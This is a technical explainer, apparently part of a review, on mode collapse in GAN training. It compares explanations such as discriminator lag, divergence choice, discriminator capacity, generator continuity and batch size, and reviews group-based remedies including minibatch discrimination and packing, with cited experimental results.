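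The generator gains from repeating an output only until the discriminator's next updates. The discriminator is momentarily weak because its score for each sample doesn't account for repetition, and it can correct for this only when it is updated. If the discriminator were frozen, the gain would never end, and training would not push the generator away from its first choice.

### Are the steps too small for this?

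The two-output cycle depends on complete best replies, but a real generator takes small steps. With small steps, moving toward the highest score can help. Suppose the generator makes 70 percent A's and the discriminator is at its optimum, with scores of 0.42 for A and 0.63 for B. A full best reply would stop producing A. A small step lowers A's share to 69 percent, which is an improvement, and after each step the updated scores are a little closer together. The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues works this way. The highest score marks the output that the generator most underproduces, so moving toward it causes trouble only if the generator overshoots.

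The discriminator does not have to be at its optimum either. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) studies games in which each player's parameters pass through smooth functions into a simpler game that is convex for one player and concave for the other. Suppose the simpler game is *strictly* convex or concave on at least one side, meaning that it has no straight stretches there. If both players move at once, in the limit of infinitely small steps, they converge to the simpler game's solution from any starting point that does not prevent them from reaching it.

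The two-output game meets this condition when the generator's share of A and each of the two scores have their own parameters, because the logarithms make the value strictly concave in the scores. The share of A then oscillates around one half by smaller and smaller amounts and settles there. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, because the same parameters affect the scores of all outputs.

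Other games fail to converge even with tiny steps. For example, suppose one player chooses $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at $x=y=0$ forever. With steps of size $\Delta$, Ge and colleagues show that each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\Delta^2}$, so the players spiral outward however small $\Delta$ is. At $\Delta=0.01$, the distance doubles about every 13,900 steps. The product $xy$ is linear in each choice, so it lacks the curvature that damps the oscillations in the two-output game.

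*A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (Yang, 2022) gives an example in which the generator actually collapses. The data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The generator multiplies a random number drawn uniformly from the same interval by its only parameter, $a$, so its outputs spread evenly from 0 to $a$, and $a=1$ is the correct answer. The discriminator is a critic with one parameter, $b$, that gives an output $x$ a penalty of $b|x|$.

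Suppose $a$ starts at 2.5 and $b$ at zero. Because the outputs are too widely spread, $b$ rises. As long as $b$ is positive, the single output that minimizes the generator's loss is 0, so $a$ shrinks. When $a$ reaches 1, the generator matches the data exactly, but $b$ is still positive and only now begins to fall. So $a$ keeps shrinking until it reaches zero, where every random input gives the same output. The critic's delay causes this collapse even though the steps are infinitely small.

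Yang shows two ways to prevent it. A strong enough penalty on large values of $b$ damps the oscillation, and $a$ settles at 1. Alternatively, $b$ can be kept at its best value for the current $a$, which requires some penalty to keep $b$ finite. The generator's loss is then proportional to $(a-1)^2$, so $a$ again goes to 1. A second version, with a charge proportional to $x^2$, collapses because the small errors from finite steps build up and drive $a$ toward zero. The outcome in these examples depends on how fast the discriminator reacts relative to the generator and how strongly the game damps oscillations. Small steps alone don't guarantee a fast enough discriminator or enough damping.

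### Do extra discriminator steps help?

If mode collapse happens because the discriminator is slow to respond to the generator, then giving the discriminator several steps for each generator step should reduce it. Goodfellow reports that this does not usually bring a clear improvement, and in late 2016 he thought the best protocol was one step for each network. This was a practitioner's judgement rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

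It does not refute the explanation, for two reasons. First, extra steps update the discriminator only *before* the generator moves, and the two-output cycle continues even when the discriminator is optimal at every turn. Second, extra steps can do harm that hides their benefit. Barnett points out that the usual advice is contradictory, since it recommends training the discriminator to its optimum to avoid mode collapse but stopping short of that to avoid vanishing gradients.

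A third and more damaging possibility is that collapse persists even when the discriminator has no delay. *Coulomb GANs* (Unterthiner, Nessler and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same point as the two-output cycle, with a generator that makes only A when the data are half A and half B, but it treats A and B as separate regions of images with nothing real in between. The optimal scores are again 1/3 throughout A and 1 throughout B, so the generator's best reply is to jump to B. But the gradient depends only on how an output's score differs from those of its immediate neighbors, and inside A they all score 1/3. The gradient is therefore zero, and the generator stays where it is. If random fluctuations carry a sample just outside A, the discriminator pushes it back.

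The convergence proof does not rule this out, because it relies on small changes to the distribution $p_G$, such as moving 1 percent of the probability from A to B. The generator is a continuous function with adjustable parameters, and to make that change it must move its outputs for some random inputs all the way from A to B. Small steps in the parameters cannot do this because, as Unterthiner and colleagues point out, those outputs have to travel the same distance however little probability moves.

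The discriminator in this example is accurate and up to date, and its scores show that B is missing, but the generator's gradient does not carry that information. A collapsed generator therefore cycles or stays put depending on whether a path of rising scores leads from one mode to the next. A discriminator that has not reached its optimum may provide such a path by giving intermediate scores to the region between them, which would allow the cycling that Metz and colleagues observed.

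*Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (2022) supports the possibility of lasting collapse with a proof for a simplified discriminator, which builds its scores from a kernel, a smooth bump of influence around each point. The analysis considers a real point isolated from the others and the generated points near it. If those generated points together have no more probability than the real point, they can settle exactly on it. If they have too much, they can instead settle in a stable arrangement close around it, however large the excess. Wider kernels make this less likely because they extend each real point's influence, so fewer modes are isolated.

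## Explanations that do not depend on timing

A generator that exploits its discriminator gains by repeating an output, because the discriminator lowers that output's score only after the repetition has begun. This gain would disappear if the discriminator stayed at its optimum as the generator changed. Under other explanations of mode collapse, the generator would lose variety even then.

Training the discriminator harder is not a clean test of this because it can also weaken the generator's gradient, as Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom note in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). The explanations still make different predictions for a discriminator that is always optimal.

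### A loss that prefers few modes

When a model cannot match the data exactly, its loss determines which errors it makes. Goodfellow illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data that come from two. For example, half the data might come from a curve centered at −3 and half from one centered at 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model can cover both clusters, with its center at 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16, or it can fit only one of them.

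| Model | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve over both clusters | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve on one cluster | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The divergence KL(data‖model) is *mode-covering*. It heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to examples in the data, so it favors the wide curve, even though that curve peaks at 0, where there is almost no data. KL(model‖data) is *mode-seeking*. It penalizes a model for producing outputs that are rare in the data, so it favors the narrow curve.

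The Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves somewhat more like the mode-seeking one, and many researchers blamed it for mode collapse. Goodfellow disagrees, because minimizing a mode-seeking divergence leads to fewer modes only when the model cannot produce them all. In the example, a model made of two bell curves could match the data, and both divergences would fall to zero. But GANs often produce fewer modes than their networks can produce, and fewer than minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence would lead to.

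GANs also drop modes when their loss approximates the mode-covering divergence. Goodfellow's evidence is f-GAN, a 2016 method by Nowozin and colleagues that can approximate many divergences. With the mode-covering one, it still produced sharp samples from a few modes. Goodfellow concludes that a defect in the training procedure, not the choice of divergence, causes GANs to drop modes.

A mode-covering loss that Goodfellow derived suggests how this can happen. For an ideal discriminator, $D/(1-D)$ equals $r=p_{\text{data}}/p_G$, and the generator minimizes $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[r(x)]$ with $r$ held fixed. A small increase in $p_G(x)$ changes both this loss and $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_G)$ at the rate $-p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_G(x)$, so each small step follows the slope of the mode-covering divergence.

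But the loss is an average over generated samples. A missing mode contributes no samples, so the loss never includes the infinite penalty that the divergence assigns to that mode. Because $r$ is fixed during the step, the generator's best response is still a single output. The f-GAN result therefore shows that changing the divergence does not stop mode collapse in GANs, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a generator actually minimized the mode-covering divergence.

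If the discriminator is always optimal, this explanation predicts missing modes only when the generator is too limited to produce them all. In that case, the same modes would stay missing, and a larger generator would recover them.

### A discriminator too small to detect repetition

The ideal discriminator can take any value at any point, but a real one has a limited number of parameters. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* shows that this limit leaves room for a generator with few distinct outputs. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all discriminators that a network with $n$ parameters can represent. The "neural net distance" between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the largest gap that any of them can produce between its average scores:

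$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\big|$$

Now draw $m$ examples from the data, and let the generator return only these, each equally often. The theorem states that the distance between this generator and the full data distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-e^{-n}$, as long as

$$m\ge\frac{c\,n\log(Ln/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

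Here $c$ is a constant and $L$ limits how quickly the discriminator's scores can change with its parameters. For a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the main factor, $n/\varepsilon^2$, is 100 million. A generator with a few times, or perhaps a few dozen times, that many outputs could fool every discriminator of this size, however varied the data are.

The proof starts with one discriminator. The probability that its average score over $m$ random examples is off by more than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $m\varepsilon^2$. There are infinitely many discriminators, but those with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores, so a finite list of roughly $(L/\varepsilon)^n$ discriminators can represent them all. Once $m$ is large enough, the probability that any discriminator on the list has such an error is tiny.

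A discriminator of unlimited size could instead memorize the $m$ outputs and give them all a score of zero. For continuous data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would then be at its maximum, $\log 2$. Showing the small discriminator more real examples would not help, because its number of parameters limits it.

The paper also proves that such a generator can be part of an approximate equilibrium, in which the discriminator outputs ½ for every input and neither network can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing. Zhao concludes more generally that a generator can win the game without capturing every aspect of the data.

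This weakness is permanent because the bound covers every discriminator of that size. Even if the discriminator were trained to its optimum, or updated after every change to the generator, it could not detect repetition.

This can explain only some kinds of mode collapse. The $m$ outputs are a random draw from the data, so they include every common mode in about the right proportion. Under the theorem, a generator can lose variety within modes and miss modes much rarer than one in $m$. The theorem does not explain a generator that produces only one cluster of an eight-cluster ring, since even a small network can learn to give high scores to the region around a missing cluster. It also shows only that a low-variety solution exists, not that training leads to it.

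Arora and Zhang looked for the effect in practice by training DCGANs with discriminators of eight widths, from 16 to 128, and keeping everything else the same. A discriminator's size grows with the square of its width, so the largest was about 64 times the size of the smallest. The number of distinct faces, estimated by the birthday test, grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test and suggest that the leveling off may reflect other limits, such as the network's depth. The growth is consistent with Metz and colleagues' stacked MNIST results, in which a larger discriminator also led to more variety.

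Arora and Zhang also tested a mixture of three generators and three discriminators, which began producing duplicate faces at the same batch size as a single DCGAN. The theorem helps explain this. The generators are trained against the average of the three discriminators' objectives, and an average cannot exceed its largest member, so three small discriminators are no harder to fool than the best of them.

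### A continuous generator and separate clusters

A neural network generator is normally a continuous function, so its output cannot jump as its random input changes. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) considers data at only two points, −2 and 2, with random inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. A perfect generator would jump from −2 to 2, but a continuous one must pass through every value in between. If its output changes by at most 20 units per unit of input, crossing the gap takes up at least a tenth of the input range, so at least 10 percent of its samples fall where there are no data. A generator that always returned 2 would produce none of these bad samples.

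*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that a continuous generator covering separate pieces of data must sometimes produce samples outside them. No training method can remove this constraint, which *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) expresses as an upper limit on the generator's precision.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate how steep the generator must be. Its Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(G)$, is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. To match two equally common bell-shaped clusters with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centers a distance $s$ apart, using normally distributed inputs, it needs

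$$\mathrm{Lip}(G)\ge\sigma\,e^{s^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

For the clusters at −3 and 3, the constant must be at least 90. If they were 10 units apart instead of 6, it would have to be at least 268,000. Developers often limit the steepness of their networks to stabilize training, so Salmona and colleagues describe a provable trade-off between stable training and the ability to represent separate modes. In their experiments, diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small steps, did not show the same limitation.

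Rare modes are affected most. Suppose 90 percent of the data lie in one region and 10 percent in another, 6 units away, and the generator's Lipschitz constant is at most 10. Salmona and colleagues' main inequality implies that if the generator places 90 percent of its samples in the large region, it can place at most 3 percent in the small one, and at least 7 percent must fall in between. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 5, the small region gets at most 0.65 percent.

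Khayatkhoei and colleagues observed this kind of compromise when they trained a GAN on several separate line segments. In all five runs, the generator learned the same connected shape, which joined the segments without crossing the empty center. A version that had ten generators and learned how often to use each one reproduced the separate segments. When the ten generators, which outnumbered the segments, were instead fixed to be used equally often, they covered some segments only partly.

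But continuity alone cannot explain severe collapse. The ordinary-sized generators that produced all 1,000 digit combinations in Metz and colleagues' tests were also continuous. Continuity forces a generator to make some bad samples or leave something out, but it doesn't require leaving out most of the data.

A fully trained discriminator could even make the omissions worse. It would give samples between the modes a score close to zero, and the non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Omitting a rare mode could then add less to the generator's loss than producing the samples between that mode and the others.

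### Batches too small to include every mode

Each training step uses a batch of examples, and a small batch leaves out most of the rarer modes. A mode that makes up 0.1 percent of the data appears in about 23 percent of batches of 256 examples, but in 87 percent of batches of 2,048.

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), Brock, Donahue and Simonyan tested larger batches while developing BigGAN, which generates photographs of a requested class. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept the networks the same size.

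| Batch size | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.65 | 52.52 |
| 512 | 15.30 | 58.77 |
| 1,024 | 14.88 | 63.03 |
| 2,048 | 12.39 | 76.85 |

Brock and colleagues conjecture that larger batches help because each batch covers more modes, which gives both networks better gradients. They did not test this by measuring which modes the generator produced, and larger batches also make gradients less noisy for reasons unrelated to modes.

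The Inception score is especially weak evidence here. BigGAN receives the class as an input, so the labels vary even if every image within a class is the same. Brock and colleagues drew a finished model's random inputs from a narrower range, which makes the images better but less varied. At the setting with the highest Inception score, the score rose from about 99 to 206, while the FID worsened from 8.7 to 25. The FID in the batch experiment is more informative because it responds to variety, but it also improves when individual images get better.

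A fully trained discriminator would solve only part of this problem. It would have learned from many batches and could take every mode into account, but each generator step would still rely on the few samples in its own batch.

The same paper describes a different failure, "training collapse," in which the whole training run breaks down rather than just losing variety. Larger batches produced better scores sooner but made training less stable. With batches of 2,048, training broke down after 732,000 steps, so Brock and colleagues reported scores from just before that point. Some of the generator's weights had grown throughout training and exploded at the breakdown, when the discriminator's loss also jumped. A strong penalty on the discriminator's gradients prevented the breakdown but lowered the Inception score by 45 percent.

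### Numerical effects in toy models

Yang uses the one-parameter generator described earlier, which matches the data at $a=1$ and collapses at $a=0$, to identify two numerical causes of collapse.

The first critic charges each output $b|x|$. Its slope jumps from $-b$ to $b$ at zero, so as long as $b$ is positive, it pushes outputs toward zero from both sides with a force that does not weaken as they get closer. They can therefore reach zero in a finite time and merge into a single point. Yang conjectures that collapse may generally occur where the discriminator's gradient is discontinuous. If the penalty on large $b$ has strength $c$, between 0 and 1, the generator collapses whenever its starting value exceeds

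$$1+e^{c\pi/\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

With no penalty, the threshold is 2. With $c=0.5$, it is about 7.1.

The second critic applies a penalty proportional to $x^2$. Its push weakens near zero, so collapse depends on the errors from finite steps and becomes complete only when the computer rounds a tiny value of $a$ down to exactly zero. Yang's proof applies only when damping is very weak. With steps of size 0.1, $c$ must be below about 0.0007.

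Like the exploitation account, both of these mechanisms depend on the discriminator's delay, because keeping $b$ at its best value prevents them. The only exception is a generator that starts at $a=0$, which may stay collapsed. Yang gives another example in which the data are spread symmetrically around a center and the generator returns only the center. For a simplified type of discriminator, the pushes in opposite directions cancel exactly, so the generator receives no gradient even though it has lost all variety.

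### Which observations fit which explanation

Three observations help to separate the explanations: some generators cycle between modes, some keep missing the same ones, and results often improve with scale.

| Explanation | Cycling | Stable omission | Improvement with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a delayed discriminator | Yes | Only if the generator gets stuck | No clear prediction |
| Loss that prefers few modes | No | Yes, if the generator is too limited | Yes, with a larger generator |
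| Discriminator too small | No | Yes, for rare modes and variety within modes | Yes, with a larger discriminator |
| Continuous generator | No | Yes, especially for rare modes | Yes, if the larger generator can be steeper |
| Batches too small | Possibly, through noise | Possibly, for rare modes | Yes, with larger batches |
| Numerical effects | Oscillation before collapse | Yes, once collapse is complete | No clear prediction |

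Cycling is the strongest evidence for exploitation. Metz and colleagues' generator moved from one cluster of the ring to the next, so it was able to produce each of them. A fixed limit on either network would not explain why the generator kept abandoning clusters it could already produce.

Stable omission of modes suggests a cause that does not depend on timing. Khayatkhoei and colleagues' generator learned the same compromise in every run, and *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* reports that a standard GAN became stuck on one of two clusters when one was twice as common as the other. Exploiting a momentary weakness could have started such a collapse, but something else must have sustained it.

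Improvement with scale is harder to interpret, because larger systems usually differ in several ways. When Brock and colleagues made BigGAN's layers 50 percent wider, for instance, the FID fell from 12.39 to 9.54, but this roughly doubled the size of both networks. Arora and Zhang changed only the discriminator, so their experiment more specifically supports the idea that the discriminator's size limits variety.

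Several causes can also act in the same run. A generator may stop producing a rare mode because the discriminator briefly scores other outputs higher, and then fail to recover it because its outputs would have to cross a region that the discriminator has since learned to reject.

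## Discriminators that judge several samples together

The exploitation account of mode collapse assumes a discriminator that scores each sample separately, so the generator can repeat an output without lowering its score. A discriminator that receives several samples at once can instead score them as a group, and can therefore distinguish sixty copies of one photograph from sixty real photographs, even if the copied photograph is perfect.

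The change also breaks the argument that the best reply to a fixed discriminator is a single output. That argument relied on the generator's loss being linear in $p_G$. If the discriminator scores pairs, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost to the generator of producing the pair $(x,y)$, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{x,y}p_G(x)\,p_G(y)\,c(x,y).$$

The generator draws the two samples independently, so training can't directly control which outputs are paired. It can only change how often the generator produces each output, and that frequency now enters the loss twice, once for each sample.

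In the earlier example, half the data are A, half are B, and the generator makes only A. Suppose the discriminator can tell only whether two samples match. Half of the real pairs match and all of the generated ones do, so its optimal score is 1/3 for a matching pair and 1 for a mixed pair. If the discriminator is then held fixed, a generator that makes A with probability $a$ has a non-saturating loss of $[a^2+(1-a)^2]\log 3$, which is 1.10 if it makes only A or only B, and 0.55 if it makes them equally often. The even mix therefore minimizes the generator's loss, even if the discriminator never learns anything more.

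However, matching alone doesn't give the right proportions. If 90 percent of the data were A, the generator's best response to this kind of discriminator would still be an even mix. Practical designs therefore combine information about the group with information about each sample.

### Minibatch discrimination

Salimans and colleagues proposed the first widely known design, minibatch discrimination, named after the small batches that networks train on. The discriminator still gives each image its own score, but one of its later layers also measures how close the image is to the others in its batch:

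1. The earlier layers turn image $x_i$ into a list of $A$ features, $f(x_i)$.
2. The new layer multiplies $f(x_i)$ by a learned tensor $T$, a three-dimensional array of $A\times B\times C$ adjustable numbers. The result is a matrix $M_i$ with $B$ rows and $C$ columns, in which each row is a different summary of the image.
3. For each row $b$ and each pair of images, the layer adds up the absolute differences between the two rows, which is their L1 distance. It converts this distance into a closeness, $c_b(x_i,x_j)=\exp(-\|M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\|_1)$.
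4. It sums the closeness over the batch, $o(x_i)_b=\sum_j c_b(x_i,x_j)$.
5. It attaches the $B$ sums to the original features $f(x_i)$ and passes everything to the next layer as side information.

Two identical rows have a closeness of 1, and two rows 3 apart have a closeness of 0.05. In a batch of 64 identical images, each sum is 64, counting an image's closeness to itself. If every pair of images were 3 apart, each sum would be about 4. Real and generated images go through the layer in separate batches, so a collapsed generator produces noticeably high sums. Training also adjusts $T$, which lets the discriminator learn the kinds of similarity that best distinguish generated batches from real ones.

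The layer makes the gradient for each image depend on the other images in the batch, so the gradients can push similar images apart. This coordination was missing when all the outputs moved toward a single point. But the layer treats all positions in the batch alike, so identical images still receive identical gradients. It should therefore be better at preventing a complete collapse than at reversing one.

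Adding up distances over a batch can hide a partial collapse. *Evaluation of 3D GANs for Lung Tissue Modelling in Pulmonary CT* (2022) points out that if one mode lies far from the rest, its large distances can make the whole batch seem varied. The paper instead uses each image's distance to its nearest neighbor in the batch. The original design is less affected than a sum of plain distances because it applies an exponential, so a distant image adds almost nothing to the sum while a duplicate adds 1.

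Salimans and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated MNIST digits from real ones. When the model was trained with minibatch discrimination, the workers were right in 52.4 percent of 2,000 votes, barely better than guessing. For the best CIFAR-10 model, the workers were right 78.7 percent of the time and the researchers more than 95 percent. Removing the minibatch layer from the full set of techniques lowered the Inception score by a very large amount, more than withholding class labels during training did.

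The votes measure realism, and the Inception score can't detect repetition within a class, so neither result shows how much of the data's variety the generator covered.

### Feature matching

The same paper proposed feature matching, which gives the generator a different loss:

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}f(G(z))\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is again a list of features from inside the discriminator, which is trained in the usual way. The generator is trained to make the average features of its samples equal those of real examples, rather than to raise the discriminator's score. Salimans and colleagues intended this to stop the generator from overtraining on the current discriminator.

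Feature matching also judges samples as a group, because it compares the average of their features with the data's average. For fixed features, a generator that produces only one output can match the data perfectly only if that output's features equal the data's average. Suppose a feature is 1 for A and −1 for B, and the data are half of each, so the average is 0. An even mix of A and B matches that average, but neither does alone. A single in-between image with a value of 0 would also match, so matching the averages doesn't guarantee variety.

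The two methods had opposite strengths in semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Salimans and colleagues used the discriminator as the classifier and gave it an extra class for generated images. This let it also learn from unlabeled real images, since each had to belong to one of the original classes. Trained with feature matching and only 100 labeled digits, it averaged 93 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

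The generator's digits in those runs were easy to tell from real ones. Minibatch discrimination gave much better digits, but Salimans and colleagues wrote in one place that it "does not work at all" for semi-supervised learning and in another only that the resulting classifier was not as good. They gave no error figures for that classifier and wrote that they did not yet fully understand how the generator and the classifier interact.

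### Minibatch standard deviation

Minibatch discrimination needs a large learned tensor. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) replaced this method with a layer that has no learned parameters and no settings to tune. The layer computes the standard deviation of each feature at each image position across the batch, averages these values into a single number, and passes that number to the rest of the discriminator as an extra feature. The number is near zero for a collapsed batch.

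Karras and colleagues compared both layers using a distance between small patches of generated and real images, where lower is better. On CelebA faces, the distance was 8.07 with neither layer, 9.84 with minibatch discrimination and 7.04 with the standard deviation layer. On photographs of bedrooms, it was 6.54, 8.43 and 6.48. Minibatch discrimination gave worse results on both collections, and the standard deviation layer clearly helped only on faces. Even on faces, the distance for the finest details rose from 9.20 to 13.94 with that layer, while coarser structure improved. Karras and colleagues deliberately used short runs and small networks, and the distance mixes image quality with variety.

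A generator can also match a single measure of spread while missing whole clusters. The generator that makes only every other cluster of the eight-cluster ring has the right standard deviation, so that measure doesn't detect the missing clusters, and neither does the FID formula.

### Packing

Lin and colleagues introduced packing, in which the discriminator receives $m$ samples at once, all real or all generated, and gives the whole pack one label. The generator, loss and training settings stay the same. Only the discriminator's input layer grows. For MNIST, it takes a stack of $m$ images instead of one. The number in a name such as PacGAN2 is the pack size.

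The samples in a pack are independent, so a packed discriminator compares $P^m$, the distribution of $m$ draws from the data, with $Q^m$, the distribution of $m$ draws from the generator. Packing changes which generators look bad, as shown by the two generators that illustrated $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ mode collapse. The data is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. $Q_1$ omits the lowest fifth of that interval, and $Q_2$ has density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data.

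A real pair has at least one member in the lowest fifth with probability $1-0.8^2=0.36$, and $Q_1$ never produces such a pair, so the distance for $Q_1$ over pairs is 0.36.

For $Q_2$, the density of a pair is $0.6^2=0.36$ if both members are in the lower half, $0.6\times1.4=0.84$ if they are in different halves, and $1.4^2=1.96$ if both are in the upper half. The density of real pairs is 1 everywhere. Real pairs are therefore more common in the first two cases, which have probabilities 0.25 and 0.5 under the data, and the distance is

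$$0.25(1-0.36)+0.5(1-0.84)=0.24.$$

Larger packs widen the gap:

| Samples per pack | $Q_1$, which omits a region | $Q_2$, which is uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Lin and colleagues generalized this example. For any generator at distance $\tau$ from the data, the distance between packs is at most $1-(1-\tau)^m$, the value that $Q_1$ reaches. Their theorems give the exact range of pack distances for generators with a given severity of mode collapse and for generators without it. Generators with severe collapse fall near the top of the possible range, and those with mild collapse near the bottom. In one case with $\tau=0.11$, the two ranges stop overlapping once packs hold about five samples. Minimizing the distance between packs therefore discourages a generator from omitting regions, even when minimizing the ordinary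 distance does not.

Packing penalizes obviously bad samples just as heavily. If a generator matches the data four fifths of the time and otherwise produces noise, its distance from the data is also 0.2 for single samples and 0.36 for pairs. Packing penalizes a mild imbalance spread over many outputs less heavily.

The theorems assume an ideal discriminator, unlimited data and a loss equal to the total variation distance, which GANs don't use in practice. The choice of loss matters because, as *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes, the KL divergence between packs is $m$ times the divergence between single samples, so under that loss packing would leave every comparison between generators unchanged.

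The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between these cases. Lin and colleagues could not prove an equally sharp result for it, but they gave an example of two generators that both have a divergence of 0.164 for single samples. One omits the lowest 40 percent of the interval, and the other underproduces most of the interval without omitting any of it. For pairs of samples, the divergences are 0.30 and 0.28, a much smaller gap than the theory for total variation might suggest.

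### How packing performed

Lin and colleagues first tested packing on the ring of 8 clusters and the grid of 25. All methods used the same generator, and the results are averages over ten runs. The reverse KL divergence, in parentheses, is lower when the modes are better balanced.

| Method | Modes found on the ring | Modes found on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 6.3 (0.45) | 17.3 (0.70) |
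| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 (1.93) | 23.8 (0.17) |
| PacGAN2 | 7.9 (0.07) | 23.8 (0.13) |
| PacGAN4 | 7.8 (0.07) | 24.8 (0.04) |

Packing improved coverage on both the grid and the ring. Minibatch discrimination improved coverage on the grid but reduced it on the ring, where the generator produced no modes in two of ten runs. Packing did not improve individual samples. On the grid, 93.6 percent of PacGAN4's samples fell near a cluster, compared with 94.8 percent for the standard GAN.

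A packed discriminator has more parameters, which might explain the gain. To test this, Lin and colleagues varied the width of the discriminator's hidden layers from 50 to 250 units on the grid dataset. Size had little effect on any method, and the packed versions kept their advantage. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that extra capacity is not the main reason packing works.

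On stacked MNIST, Lin and colleagues used an ordinary DCGAN and two smaller designs, in which the discriminator was a quarter or half the size of the generator. The table shows how many of the 1,000 digit combinations each method found. Unrolled GANs and VEEGAN are earlier methods for reducing mode collapse. Unrolled GANs factor the discriminator's next updates into the generator's training, and VEEGAN adds a network that maps images back to random inputs.

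| Method | Ordinary DCGAN design | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| Unrolled GAN | 49 | 327 | 817 |
| VEEGAN | 150 | not tested | not tested |
| Packs of two | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| Packs of four | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

In the first setting, generators trained with packs of two, three or four samples produced every combination in every run. The generator received two updates for each discriminator update, which should have made the discriminator lag more than usual. Packing still worked, which suggests that a better loss can prevent collapse without a faster discriminator.

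The comparisons with other methods are weaker. Lin and colleagues copied the figures for unrolled GANs and VEEGAN from earlier papers, and in the two settings with small discriminators they trained for five times as long as Metz and colleagues, who introduced unrolling. With a half-size discriminator, the results for packing, unrolling and minibatch discrimination are too close to rank, and packs of four did slightly worse than packs of two. The DCGAN baseline is also poor, since Metz and colleagues had already found all 1,000 combinations with an ordinary GAN and a large enough discriminator.

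Minibatch discrimination may have done badly in the first setting because it increased the discriminator's size to 48 million parameters, compared with 4.3 million with or without packing. Lin and colleagues also concluded that it is very sensitive to the experimental setting, because the same architecture covered the modes well on the grid and badly on the ring. This sensitivity may explain why it was very valuable in Salimans and colleagues' experiments but unhelpful in those by Karras and colleagues.

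Packing also reduced repetition on CelebA. With the smallest discriminator, every batch of 1,024 DCGAN faces contained a near-duplicate, compared with a third of the batches from PacDCGAN2, the packed version. With the largest discriminator, 65 percent of DCGAN batches and 17 percent of PacDCGAN2 batches contained one. Packing helped with the Wasserstein loss too, where packs of two raised the number of digit combinations generated on stacked MNIST from 314 to 928.

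A small independent test found a much smaller benefit from packing. Hong (2019), in *Comparison of Generative Adversarial Networks Architectures Which Reduce Mode Collapse*, trained three GANs on ordinary MNIST and classified 100 digits from each in ten trials. The KL divergence from an even spread over the digits was 0.58 for DCGAN, 0.52 with packs of two and 0.88 for VEEGAN. Both DCGAN and the packed version made too many 0s, 1s and 7s and too few 2s and 4s. Hong could not tell whether packing's small advantage was due to chance.

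### Small groups and rare modes

A group of samples is unlikely to reveal that a rare mode is missing, because most groups of real samples don't contain it either. If a generator omits a mode that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, packing raises the total variation distance between real and generated samples from 0.001 to about 0.002 for pairs and 0.004 for packs of four. Even among real batches of 64, only 6 percent contain that mode. An ideal discriminator with unlimited data could use such small differences, but a real one has to find them in noisy samples.

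Exact repetition is also hard to detect in small groups. If a generator can make 160,000 equally likely faces, roughly Arora and Zhang's estimate for DCGAN, then a face repeats in an average of one in 160,000 pairs and in about 1.3 percent of batches of 64. Showing the discriminator packs of two reduced duplicates on CelebA, but it is very unlikely to have done so because the packs themselves contained duplicates. The discriminator may have used looser similarities between faces, such as a shared pose or background, although Lin and colleagues did not test this.

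Larger groups make the discriminator's task too easy in another way. Lucas, Tallec and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mixed batches and symmetric discriminators for GAN training* that one bad sample reveals that the whole group is generated. If a tenth of the generated images have a visible flaw, 19 percent of pairs and 99.9 percent of groups of 64 contain at least one flawed image. The discriminator can then reject nearly every large group for its flaws, without learning about variety.

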